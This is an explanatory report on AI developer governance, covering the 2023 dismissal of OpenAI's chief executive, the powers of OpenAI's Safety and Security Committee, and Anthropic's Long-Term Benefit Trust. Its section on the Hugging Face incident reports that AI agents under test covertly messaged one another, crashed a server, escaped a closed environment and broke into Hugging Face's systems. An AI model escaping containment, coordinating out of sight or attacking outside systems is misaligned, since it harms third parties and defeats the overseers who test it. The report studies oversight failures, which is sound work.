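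McCauley told the court that she had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. That structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, but she said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty.

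Sutskever supplied the most detailed accusations. At the independent directors' request, he compiled a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

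Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted under questioning that he had checked very little. One accusation was that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through the internal board that reviewed releases for safety. The memo relied on Murati's account to Sutskever of what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He also didn't speak to several other people whom the memo named as witnesses. When a lawyer asked him why, he said that it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he didn't say that any of the accusations were false.

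Murati confirmed much of this. She testified that Altman was at times deceptive and would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she described her concerns as "completely management related".

These accounts overlap partly because they share a source. Sutskever relied on Murati, and Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had strengthened the directors' own. The ChatGPT episode is firmer evidence, because the directors experienced it themselves. Most of the witnesses also had an interest in how the events were judged. Toner and McCauley were defending their votes, and Musk's lawyers represented Zilis. Sutskever had less reason to attack the company, since his stake in it was worth about $7 billion when he testified at the trial, according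 to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

### The WilmerHale review and Altman's account

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which found that:

- a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the dismissal;
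- the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons;
- the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers or business partners;
- the board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns;
- the board had the legal discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

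The new board declared full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat. Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith but had not foreseen some of the instability that followed, according to OODAloop (2024).

The summary is only a limited vindication. It accepted that the old board dismissed Altman because the directors believed he had not been candid, but it did not say whether they were right. The finding on safety is also compatible with Toner's account, since directors could lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he told them about safety processes, without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

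WilmerHale apparently never wrote a full report. The journalist Ronan Farrow said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the firm delivered its findings orally, whereas its investigations of Enron and WorldCom produced hundreds of published pages. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the work, got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back. That doesn't make them biased, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. But without a report, outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the directors' evidence.

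Altman denies having lied. In court he attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, which is close to the review's wording. He said he was "not trying to deceive the board" and regretted the misunderstandings. He also called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the directors had offered little justification, according to Quartz (2026). The main disagreement is whether the directors lost trust because Altman misled them or because the two sides misunderstood each other, and the published evidence doesn't settle it.

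### Why the board gave way

The directors failed to make their dismissal of Altman last, even if they were right about him. The four main explanations for this lead to different predictions.

The board's lack of information explains why it wanted Altman gone better than it explains why he came back. The directors struggled to judge Altman and to defend their decision. Their evidence was second-hand, and they apparently couldn't or wouldn't show it even to the chief executive they had just appointed. But if poor information had caused the reversal, the people who knew more than the directors should have stood by the dismissal. Murati had provided much of the evidence and Sutskever had assembled it, yet both signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. Better information might still have won over other employees.

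Poor preparation fits more of the facts. The opposition largely centred on how the directors acted, as we would expect if that was the cause. Murati testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The directors had also chosen Murati as interim chief executive without making sure of her support. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and was unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, not realizing that her own backing would do that.

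The directors kept their plan secret, however, because they believed that Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he found out. Consulting Microsoft and the senior staff first would have made the dismissal more orderly, but any of them could have warned him. The directors could still have prepared a fuller public explanation, lined up a successor, and interviewed a few of the witnesses in Sutskever's memo, though some of those interviews might have leaked too.

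The board was so small that each side had a reason to act before the other did, which explains the timing of the dismissal. The blogger Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that if Altman had succeeded in removing Toner over a paper she had published, he would have had a temporary majority and could have appointed friendly directors. The close balance of votes was also why the board had been unable to agree on new members. Altman would have had a majority only if Sutskever had sided with him and Brockman, making the vote three to two. This was plausible, since Sutskever admitted that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave.

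A larger board might not have upheld the dismissal either. By Sutskever's account, the earlier, larger board was too friendly to Altman to dismiss him at all. With Altman and Brockman off the board, the three independent directors held three of the four remaining seats, so they were not outvoted when Sutskever changed sides.

The remaining possibility is that staff and investors could defeat the board's legal power by leaving. This fits what happened, because the directors gave in once the threat to leave became credible, without losing a vote or court case. WilmerHale later confirmed that they had been entitled to dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft's offer of jobs removed most of what staff stood to lose by quitting. Signing the letter also carried little risk, because nobody had to leave unless the board refused to give way. Each new signature made it less attractive to stay, since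 those who did might be left without colleagues at a company with an uncertain supply of money and computing power.

The threat would have worked even on directors who cared only about the mission. If they had refused, Altman and most of the staff could have continued the same work inside Microsoft, where the charity would have had no say. By giving in, they kept the work under a charity's board, with D'Angelo still on it and an investigation promised. The directors' duty to humanity gave them no way to keep the staff, and having no shares in OpenAI did not protect them from this kind of pressure.

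Employees' threat to leave is the best explanation of the reversal, though the board's poor preparation probably made the threat much larger. If the board had explained its decision, it might have faced 300 signatures instead of 750 and kept enough researchers to carry on. There is no way to know, because no AI developer's board has attempted a well-prepared dismissal while facing the same kind of threat.

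### A bad structure or bad judgement?

Toner and McCauley concluded that the structure had failed. Toner told the Financial Times, in the interview *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, that after these events she found it hard to believe AI developers could govern themselves. She did not think companies' own governance structures could be relied on to withstand the money and power involved. For the same reason, she and McCauley called for outside oversight in 2024.

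Others blamed the directors. According to Gary Marcus's *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, the technology journalist Kara Swisher called them "a clod of a board" and thought they had no legitimate reason to question Altman's candour. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of OpenAI, replied that evidence that had since come out supported the board. The 2026 testimony strengthened his case on candour, but it also made the directors look careless. Swisher's criticism can therefore be partly right even if Altman did mislead the board.

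Ordinary companies regularly replace their chief executives without nearly losing their staff. This supports people who blame bad judgement, but less than it seems to, because few of those companies have a rival employer ready to hire everyone at once. Toner's conclusion also has a weakness, because she generalises from one attempt, by directors who made avoidable mistakes, to every AI developer that governs itself. Anthropic's trust, for instance, has never tried to remove a chief executive, so its power to do so is untested.

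Asked on the podcast Decoder in November 2026 whether she would vote the same way again, Toner answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that the world is in a bad position if its hopes rest on one person being trustworthy, and that she would prefer structures that involve more people with a wider range of views.

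## What can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, not to release a model. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group. OpenAI's board set it up six months after reinstating Sam Altman as chief executive. At first the committee could only make recommendations, and its members included Altman, who is no longer on it.

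### Who has sat on the committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May, with four directors leading it: Altman, the board's chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of security, alignment science and preparedness (testing for severe risks) would also serve. The head of safety systems was a member too. Including Altman, six of the nine members were reviewing the safety of their own employer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

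The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, and its recommendations included independent oversight. The board agreed, and OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) set out the new arrangement that September. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Company leaders would brief them on safety tests before major releases, and they could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns. They shared this oversight with the full board, which still included Altman.

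OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the committee stayed with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, but he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there.

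If the four earlier members all remain, the committee now has five members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. According to Inside Philanthropy, he and Altman are the only directors from that time still on the board.

### The terms with the attorneys general

OpenAI's first plan for restructuring would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have opposed the plan. After a review of about a year, they accepted a different plan that kept the nonprofit in control. The main terms on safety are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

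- The committee oversees safety and security in the development and release of models. It can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what OpenAI Group does on safety and security.
- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not investors' profits or any other interest.
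- The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group. The chair can attend all its board and committee meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything they are given on safety.
- Within a year, at least one more director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.
- OpenAI Group must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

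O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports Kolter saying that these agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. But before October 2025 those powers rested on a resolution that OpenAI's own board could have reversed. The California agreement can end only if both sides consent. The Foundation can still change the committee's authority, since the agreement requires it only to notify the attorney general before any material change, not to get permission.

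When OpenAI Group's directors vote on a safety question, they may consider only the mission, not the cost to shareholders. This is unusual, because directors of other public benefit corporations also consider profit, and one who held back a profitable model might have to explain the cost to shareholders. However, an OpenAI Group director could sincerely believe that an early release serves the mission of benefiting humanity.

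Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's filings over the years and found that its mission statement no longer mentions safety. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told the magazine that this would make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. The omission probably matters less for the committee, because the agreements make safety and security its job.

The limits of the committee's authority are less clear. OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right or the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, says OpenAI also hasn't explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The agreements mention halting a release, but not a training run or an internal test. The committee could argue that its general power to require "mitigation measures"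 covers both, but OpenAI could disagree, and outsiders can't see which reading the contract supports.

The Foundation's control also depends on a special class of shares, which the Foundation's board may choose to give up. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive.

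### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he had to answer under oath, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking questions or wanting more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

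This is the best evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. It also suggests that the committee's decisions last, at least when it asks for a delay. Staff and investors have much less reason to revolt over a late product than over a dismissed chief executive. But Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Managers might gladly accept a two-week wait for one more test, which would do OpenAI little harm, but they might react differently if the committee held back a flagship model for six months while a rival released its own.

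There were two formal requests in the 20 months after Kolter became chair. The committee may have had few serious worries, settled most of them informally, or missed problems because it relied on managers to raise them. Kolter's answer about pushback doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

GPT-6 Astra was probably a harder decision. In summer 2026 OpenAI concluded that the model might have "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, the highest level in its safety framework. Management paused some of Astra's training and testing in August until the work met stricter security rules, restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released the model in early September. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, so it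 must have approved the release or chosen not to stop it. Neither OpenAI nor Kolter appears to have explained publicly what the committee asked for beforehand.

OpenAI has been more open about decisions it attributes to the company as a whole. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, it disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It didn't mention the committee. If management chose to pause, that reflects well on management, but it isn't evidence that the committee could have forced a reluctant chief executive to do the same.

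### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A timeline that Not For Private Gain assembled from OpenAI's reports and press coverage shows that OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack.

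| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents that should have been working separately were sending one another messages | Did not realise what this meant |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity came from one of OpenAI's own evaluations | Advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents had crashed an internal server | Repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
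| 16 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack, and OpenAI had not yet recognised its own models as the attackers | Traced the attack to its models |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | Announced it publicly |

OpenAI took about a week to discover that its models had carried out the attack, and found out only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The company has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. One employee said that related incidents had been "happening for a while".

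Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before July. The chief executive could not have told it during the week when OpenAI itself didn't know, but there were earlier warnings. If the staff who saw the messages in May never reported them to senior managers, OpenAI needs firmer rules about what employees must report. If managers knew and did not inform the company's directors, Kolter's right to see what directors see would not have helped him. If the committee knew and let the tests resume on 7 July, it had enough information and made a bad decision.

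The committee's normal routine might not have helped. In 2024, OpenAI described it as briefings on safety evaluations before major releases, followed by reports on models already in use. In this case the evaluation itself caused the harm, and some of the models were unreleased. A power to stop releases is of little use in preventing harm during testing. For that, the committee would also need to hear about tests as they happen and be able to stop them.

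After the incident, OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation. That gives Kolter and his colleagues a reason to demand documents and interview staff. It also puts them in an awkward position, because a full investigation would have to cover whether the committee had been told and what it did. When Christiano joined in September, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views. The California attorney general's office has opened its own inquiry, which the committee does not control.

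### A safety framework that fell behind

The committee's judgement matters more when OpenAI's written rules are weak or out of date. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits in that document to reviewing it at least once a year, but as of September 2026 had not updated it since April 2025. The framework therefore did not describe the separate boards that the restructuring created or the committee's power to stop a release that the framework's thresholds allow.

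The framework also lacked safeguards for models with critical abilities. OpenAI planned to add them before it built such a model, but it classed Astra as critical in cybersecurity without having done so. It used isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring, which Not For Private Gain regards as improvised. On 18 August OpenAI promised to update the framework in response to Astra and the Hugging Face incident. By early September it had not published the update, although Astra was about to be released.

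In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and with the European Union's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain compared the two:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical ability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
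| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group, a committee inside the company | Judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation when a developer breaks its own framework. OpenAI wrote a weaker document than its Preparedness Framework for that law, so breaking its stricter promises would apparently cost it less. One innocent explanation is that any company would hesitate to turn its most ambitious internal policy into a legal obligation. The Preparedness Framework also remains in force, and the August pause suggests that OpenAI still used it. Even so, the committee could stop a determined management from releasing a dangerous model more reliably than either document could, because the committee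 can demand more than they require.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI Group. However, OpenAI Group's board consists entirely of nine of the Foundation's eleven directors. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano had joined both boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group.

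The table lists all eleven directors. The information on their business ties comes from Not For Private Gain and the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published on its first anniversary.

| Foundation director | Joined | On OpenAI Group's board? | On the committee? | Business ties the critics name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | 2023 | Yes | No | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
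| Sam Altman | Before 2019, returned 2024 | Yes | No | Stakes in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Before 2019 | Yes | Yes | Runs Quora, a major customer, and owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, a supplier |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 2024 | Yes | No | None |
| Zico Kolter | 2024 | No, observer | Yes (chair) | None |
| Paul Nakasone | 2024 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | 2024 | Yes | Yes | None |
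| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 2025 | Yes | No | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | 2026 | Yes | No | Runs the bank Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | 2026 | Yes | No | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | No, observer | Yes | None |

On paper, the overlap creates no conflict over safety, because directors must put the mission first on either board. Directors who attend both sets of meetings also know the business better than outsiders would. Problems arise when someone has to decide whether an issue concerns safety. If managers present a change to testing as a way to save money, nine people who discuss budgets as directors of OpenAI Group have to recognize it as a safety question. They must also be willing to overrule a plan they may have approved in the other role. If the Foundation wanted to remove an OpenAI Group director,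 that person's colleagues would hold most of the votes.

The agreements try to address this by requiring directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers, though it would be more reassuring if the Foundation chose the trainers.

The committee is better balanced than the full board, since two of its five members, Kolter and Christiano, serve only the Foundation. Delaware committees decide by majority unless their rules differ, so the two would normally need one more member's vote.

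#### Co-option

Nine of the eleven directors joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019, which gives the board a co-option of 0.82. The board that dismissed him had a co-option of 0.17 (one of six), and Coles and colleagues found an average of 0.47. Their results suggest that a board like the current one would be slower to dismiss a chief executive after a bad year.

Counting from Altman's return in November 2023 gives almost the same result. Eight directors joined after that, so co-option is 0.73. Including Taylor, who joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back, raises it to 0.82 again. Both counts leave out Altman, who got his seat back in 2024. Four of the committee's five members joined the board after 2019, a co-option of 0.8.

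These figures don't show how much influence Altman had over each appointment. The directors choose their own successors, and Christiano's appointment met the attorneys general's requirement for a second Foundation-only director. D'Angelo offers some protection, since he has voted against Altman once. Still, the directors on the board Altman rejoined in 2024 have terms much closer to his own than the directors who dismissed him did.

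#### Business ties

A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Our structure* calls every director except Altman independent. Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgement. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors then in office had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

Altman's interests are the largest. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer questioned Altman in court about owning roughly a third of Helion, an energy company expected to supply OpenAI's data centres. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and withdrawn from decisions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice.

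D'Angelo's position matters more for the committee. Shortly after the agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI signed a contract worth about $20 billion with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all own shares. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, charitable and civic groups, had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate the deal. There is no public evidence that the shares have affected any vote on safety. But a long delay to a major model could reduce both OpenAI's need for chips and the quality of the models Quora offers, which would give D'Angelo two private reasons to prefer a release. OpenAI could easily remove the doubt by replacing him on the committee.

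### Does the committee have enough help?

All five members have other work or serve part-time, so they rely on others to read test results and find out what is happening inside the company. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give out grants, and by September it had not appointed its own chief executive. Musk's lawyer told the court that Altman ran both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and asked Altman whether he could dismiss himself if he acted improperly. Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

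Taylor's testimony suggests that the Foundation's leaders don't see oversight as its main work. Not For Private Gain reports that when a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that OpenAI Group does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit makes grants. The question was about research, and it would be sensible to keep that at the company, which has the models. But a committee that checks the company's safety work needs a few people who don't report to the company's managers. The studies of banks found that risk officers did more good when they reported to the board.

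The Foundation could get staff for the committee without anyone's permission. Its board has the final say on what support the Foundation reasonably needs, and OpenAI Group has to pay for it. If the committee really has no staff, the Foundation probably hasn't insisted on any. Nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board are also directors of OpenAI Group.

Some of OpenAI's critics see value in the committee. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written soon after the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, mainly because OpenAI Group's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders when they decide on safety. It also welcomed the nonprofit's approval rights over safety decisions, including the power to halt a release. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who later signed the campaign's 2026 report, told O'Brien he was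 "cautiously optimistic" if the committee could hire staff. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters in an interview carried by LAist that the committee needed more independence to work well.

The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, concluding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. This doesn't prove that OpenAI does less safety work, since it could have moved the work elsewhere. But the committee was supposed to have regular contact with the safety teams, and each reorganisation can break up relationships through which a director might hear bad news.

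The Report Card also treats Christiano's appointment as a public relations move, because it came during an outcry over safety and about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. OpenAI may well have considered the publicity, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen someone less blunt. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. He also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the other committee members took these issues seriously.

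Christiano wants outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results that they can verify. By that standard, the committee has shown very little. Kolter's testimony about the delays is credible because he gave it under oath, but nobody outside can examine the delays. OpenAI's decision in November to let outside assessors work inside the company could help if the committee sees what they find.

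### The first annual report

The California agreement requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The restructuring took effect in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, and does not appear to have done so by early December.

The campaign wants the report to explain which decisions need the committee's approval, when the committee has delayed or halted a release, and when it first learned of the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also wants figures for the committee's staff and money, so outsiders can track them from year to year. OpenAI could leave all of this out and still meet the requirement, which is only to show progress toward the mission.

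The attorney general's office gets more information than the public does. Senior staff of OpenAI Group must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The agreement doesn't provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, and that committee has no duty to publish anything itself. The committee's two formal delays became public only because Musk sued OpenAI and Kolter had to testify.

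## How much control does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors, but it can't hold back a model or dismiss the chief executive itself. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order a model's release delayed, while the trust has to work through the directors it elects. Its control therefore depends on how they vote and on whether anyone can take its powers away.

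### How the trust works

In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic argued that ordinary company law makes directors put shareholders' money first, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. The company expected AI to have very large effects, good and bad, on people who never buy or sell anything from it. Its answer was to create an unusual shareholder with no money at stake. The arrangement works like this:

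1. The trust holds the only Class T share. It pays no dividend and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business.
2. The share lets the trust elect and remove the "Class T directors", who have four of the board's seven seats.
3. The board decides by majority. It can dismiss the chief executive or tell management to delay a model.
4. If the trustees dislike how a Class T director behaves, they can remove that person and choose someone else.

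An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that even with a majority of the board, the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee (TheWrap, *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the 2026 filing.

Trustees may also ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if a request would clearly cost far more than it was worth. This right is broad, but trustees, like the part-time directors in Adams and Ferreira's model, may not know what to ask for.

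According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), the company must warn the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a sale of most of the company's shares. An earlier version of the charter gave the trust five calendar days' notice of a transfer of half the voting power. The trustees could replace directors in that time only if they already had candidates in mind.

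### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic.

| First trustees, 2023 | Trustees in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair), Clinton Health Access Initiative | Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) |
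| Jason Matheny, RAND Corporation | Richard Fontaine, Center for a New American Security |
| Kanika Bahl, Evidence Action | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | Christopher Stubbs, Harvard physicist |
| Zach Robinson, Effective Ventures US | Vacant |

Shah is the only trustee remaining from 2023. Christiano, the trustee who knew most about how AI systems might escape control, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston thought the newer trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control less so. He noted a partial exception in Bernanke, who endorsed a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. thezvi similarly called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

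The criticism that the trustees aren't AI researchers is fair, though it matters less for a trust than for a safety committee. Trustees mainly have to pick good directors and judge how they behave, and a former central banker may do that as well as an alignment researcher could. But someone overseeing the company has to understand the safety tests, and Anthropic's trust-appointed directors aren't AI researchers either.

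The vacant seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might later want a senior job at Anthropic has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its managers, despite the ban on holding equity.

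### Seven seats and a 4–3 vote

In early October 2026, according to loops, the board stood as follows.

| Director | Role | Who elected them |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Holders of common shares |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair | Holders of common shares |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor | Holders of preferred shares |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, lead independent director | The trust |
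| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The trust, by inference |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant since May | | The trust's to fill |

Since the listing on 19 November, all voting shareholders together have elected the three directors outside the trust's control. The co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of that vote, so in practice the founders choose all three.

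Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and thezvi noticed that one of the trust's four seats comes with special terms. According to press accounts, the trust nominates that director but a committee has to consent. How much this weakens the trust depends on who sits on the committee. If the nominating committee is the one that has to consent, Daniela Amodei has a say.

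| Situation | Trust's directors | Founders' directors | Who wins if each side votes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust freely chose all four | 4 | 3 | The trust's side |
| The fourth director needed consent and sides with management | 3 | 4 | Management |
| The fourth seat is empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie |

The tie-breaking rule in the last row comes from the pre-listing charter and doesn't apply when the chief executive has a conflict of interest. Even so, an empty seat could let management win a vote in which the trust would otherwise have a majority. Removing an unsatisfactory fourth director wouldn't help much if the trust then needed consent for a replacement, because the board would again be split three against three.

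Directors don't vote in blocs as neatly as this. All seven owe the same legal duties, and a founder might well vote for a delay. But if the other three do vote together, the trust's side needs all four of its votes. Suppose each of its four directors has an 80% chance of voting to stop a dangerous release. All four would do so 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of the time. If the director who needed consent has only a 50% chance, the figure falls to 26%. Both figures are correct only if the votes are independent. In a real meeting directors persuade one another, which could raise or lower the chance.

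### What the founders and employees control

Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that Anthropic added a special share for its founders, with no time limit, after the first confidential draft. It is a single Class F share owned by Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. It has no economic value, and its voting weight adjusts so that new shares can't dilute it.

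Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how it votes, so four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the general vote. Some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't agree, the LLC's votes are generally cast in the same proportions as the public's. Dario Amodei can't direct the LLC's votes alone, whereas Musk controls SpaceX by himself, but he and his sister Daniela need only two more founders for a majority. If the group shrank to three, two people could direct the LLC's votes.

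Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they could give away even more without losing the share's vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which also have no economic value and vote only on certain limited matters. According to thezvi, the number each employee gets depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who have given up personal profit, though the charities they chose still benefit if the share price rises.

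Amazon and Google own stakes worth more than $100 billion each, but mostly through Class N shares, which normally can't vote. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each and at most 49.9% of the general vote in total.

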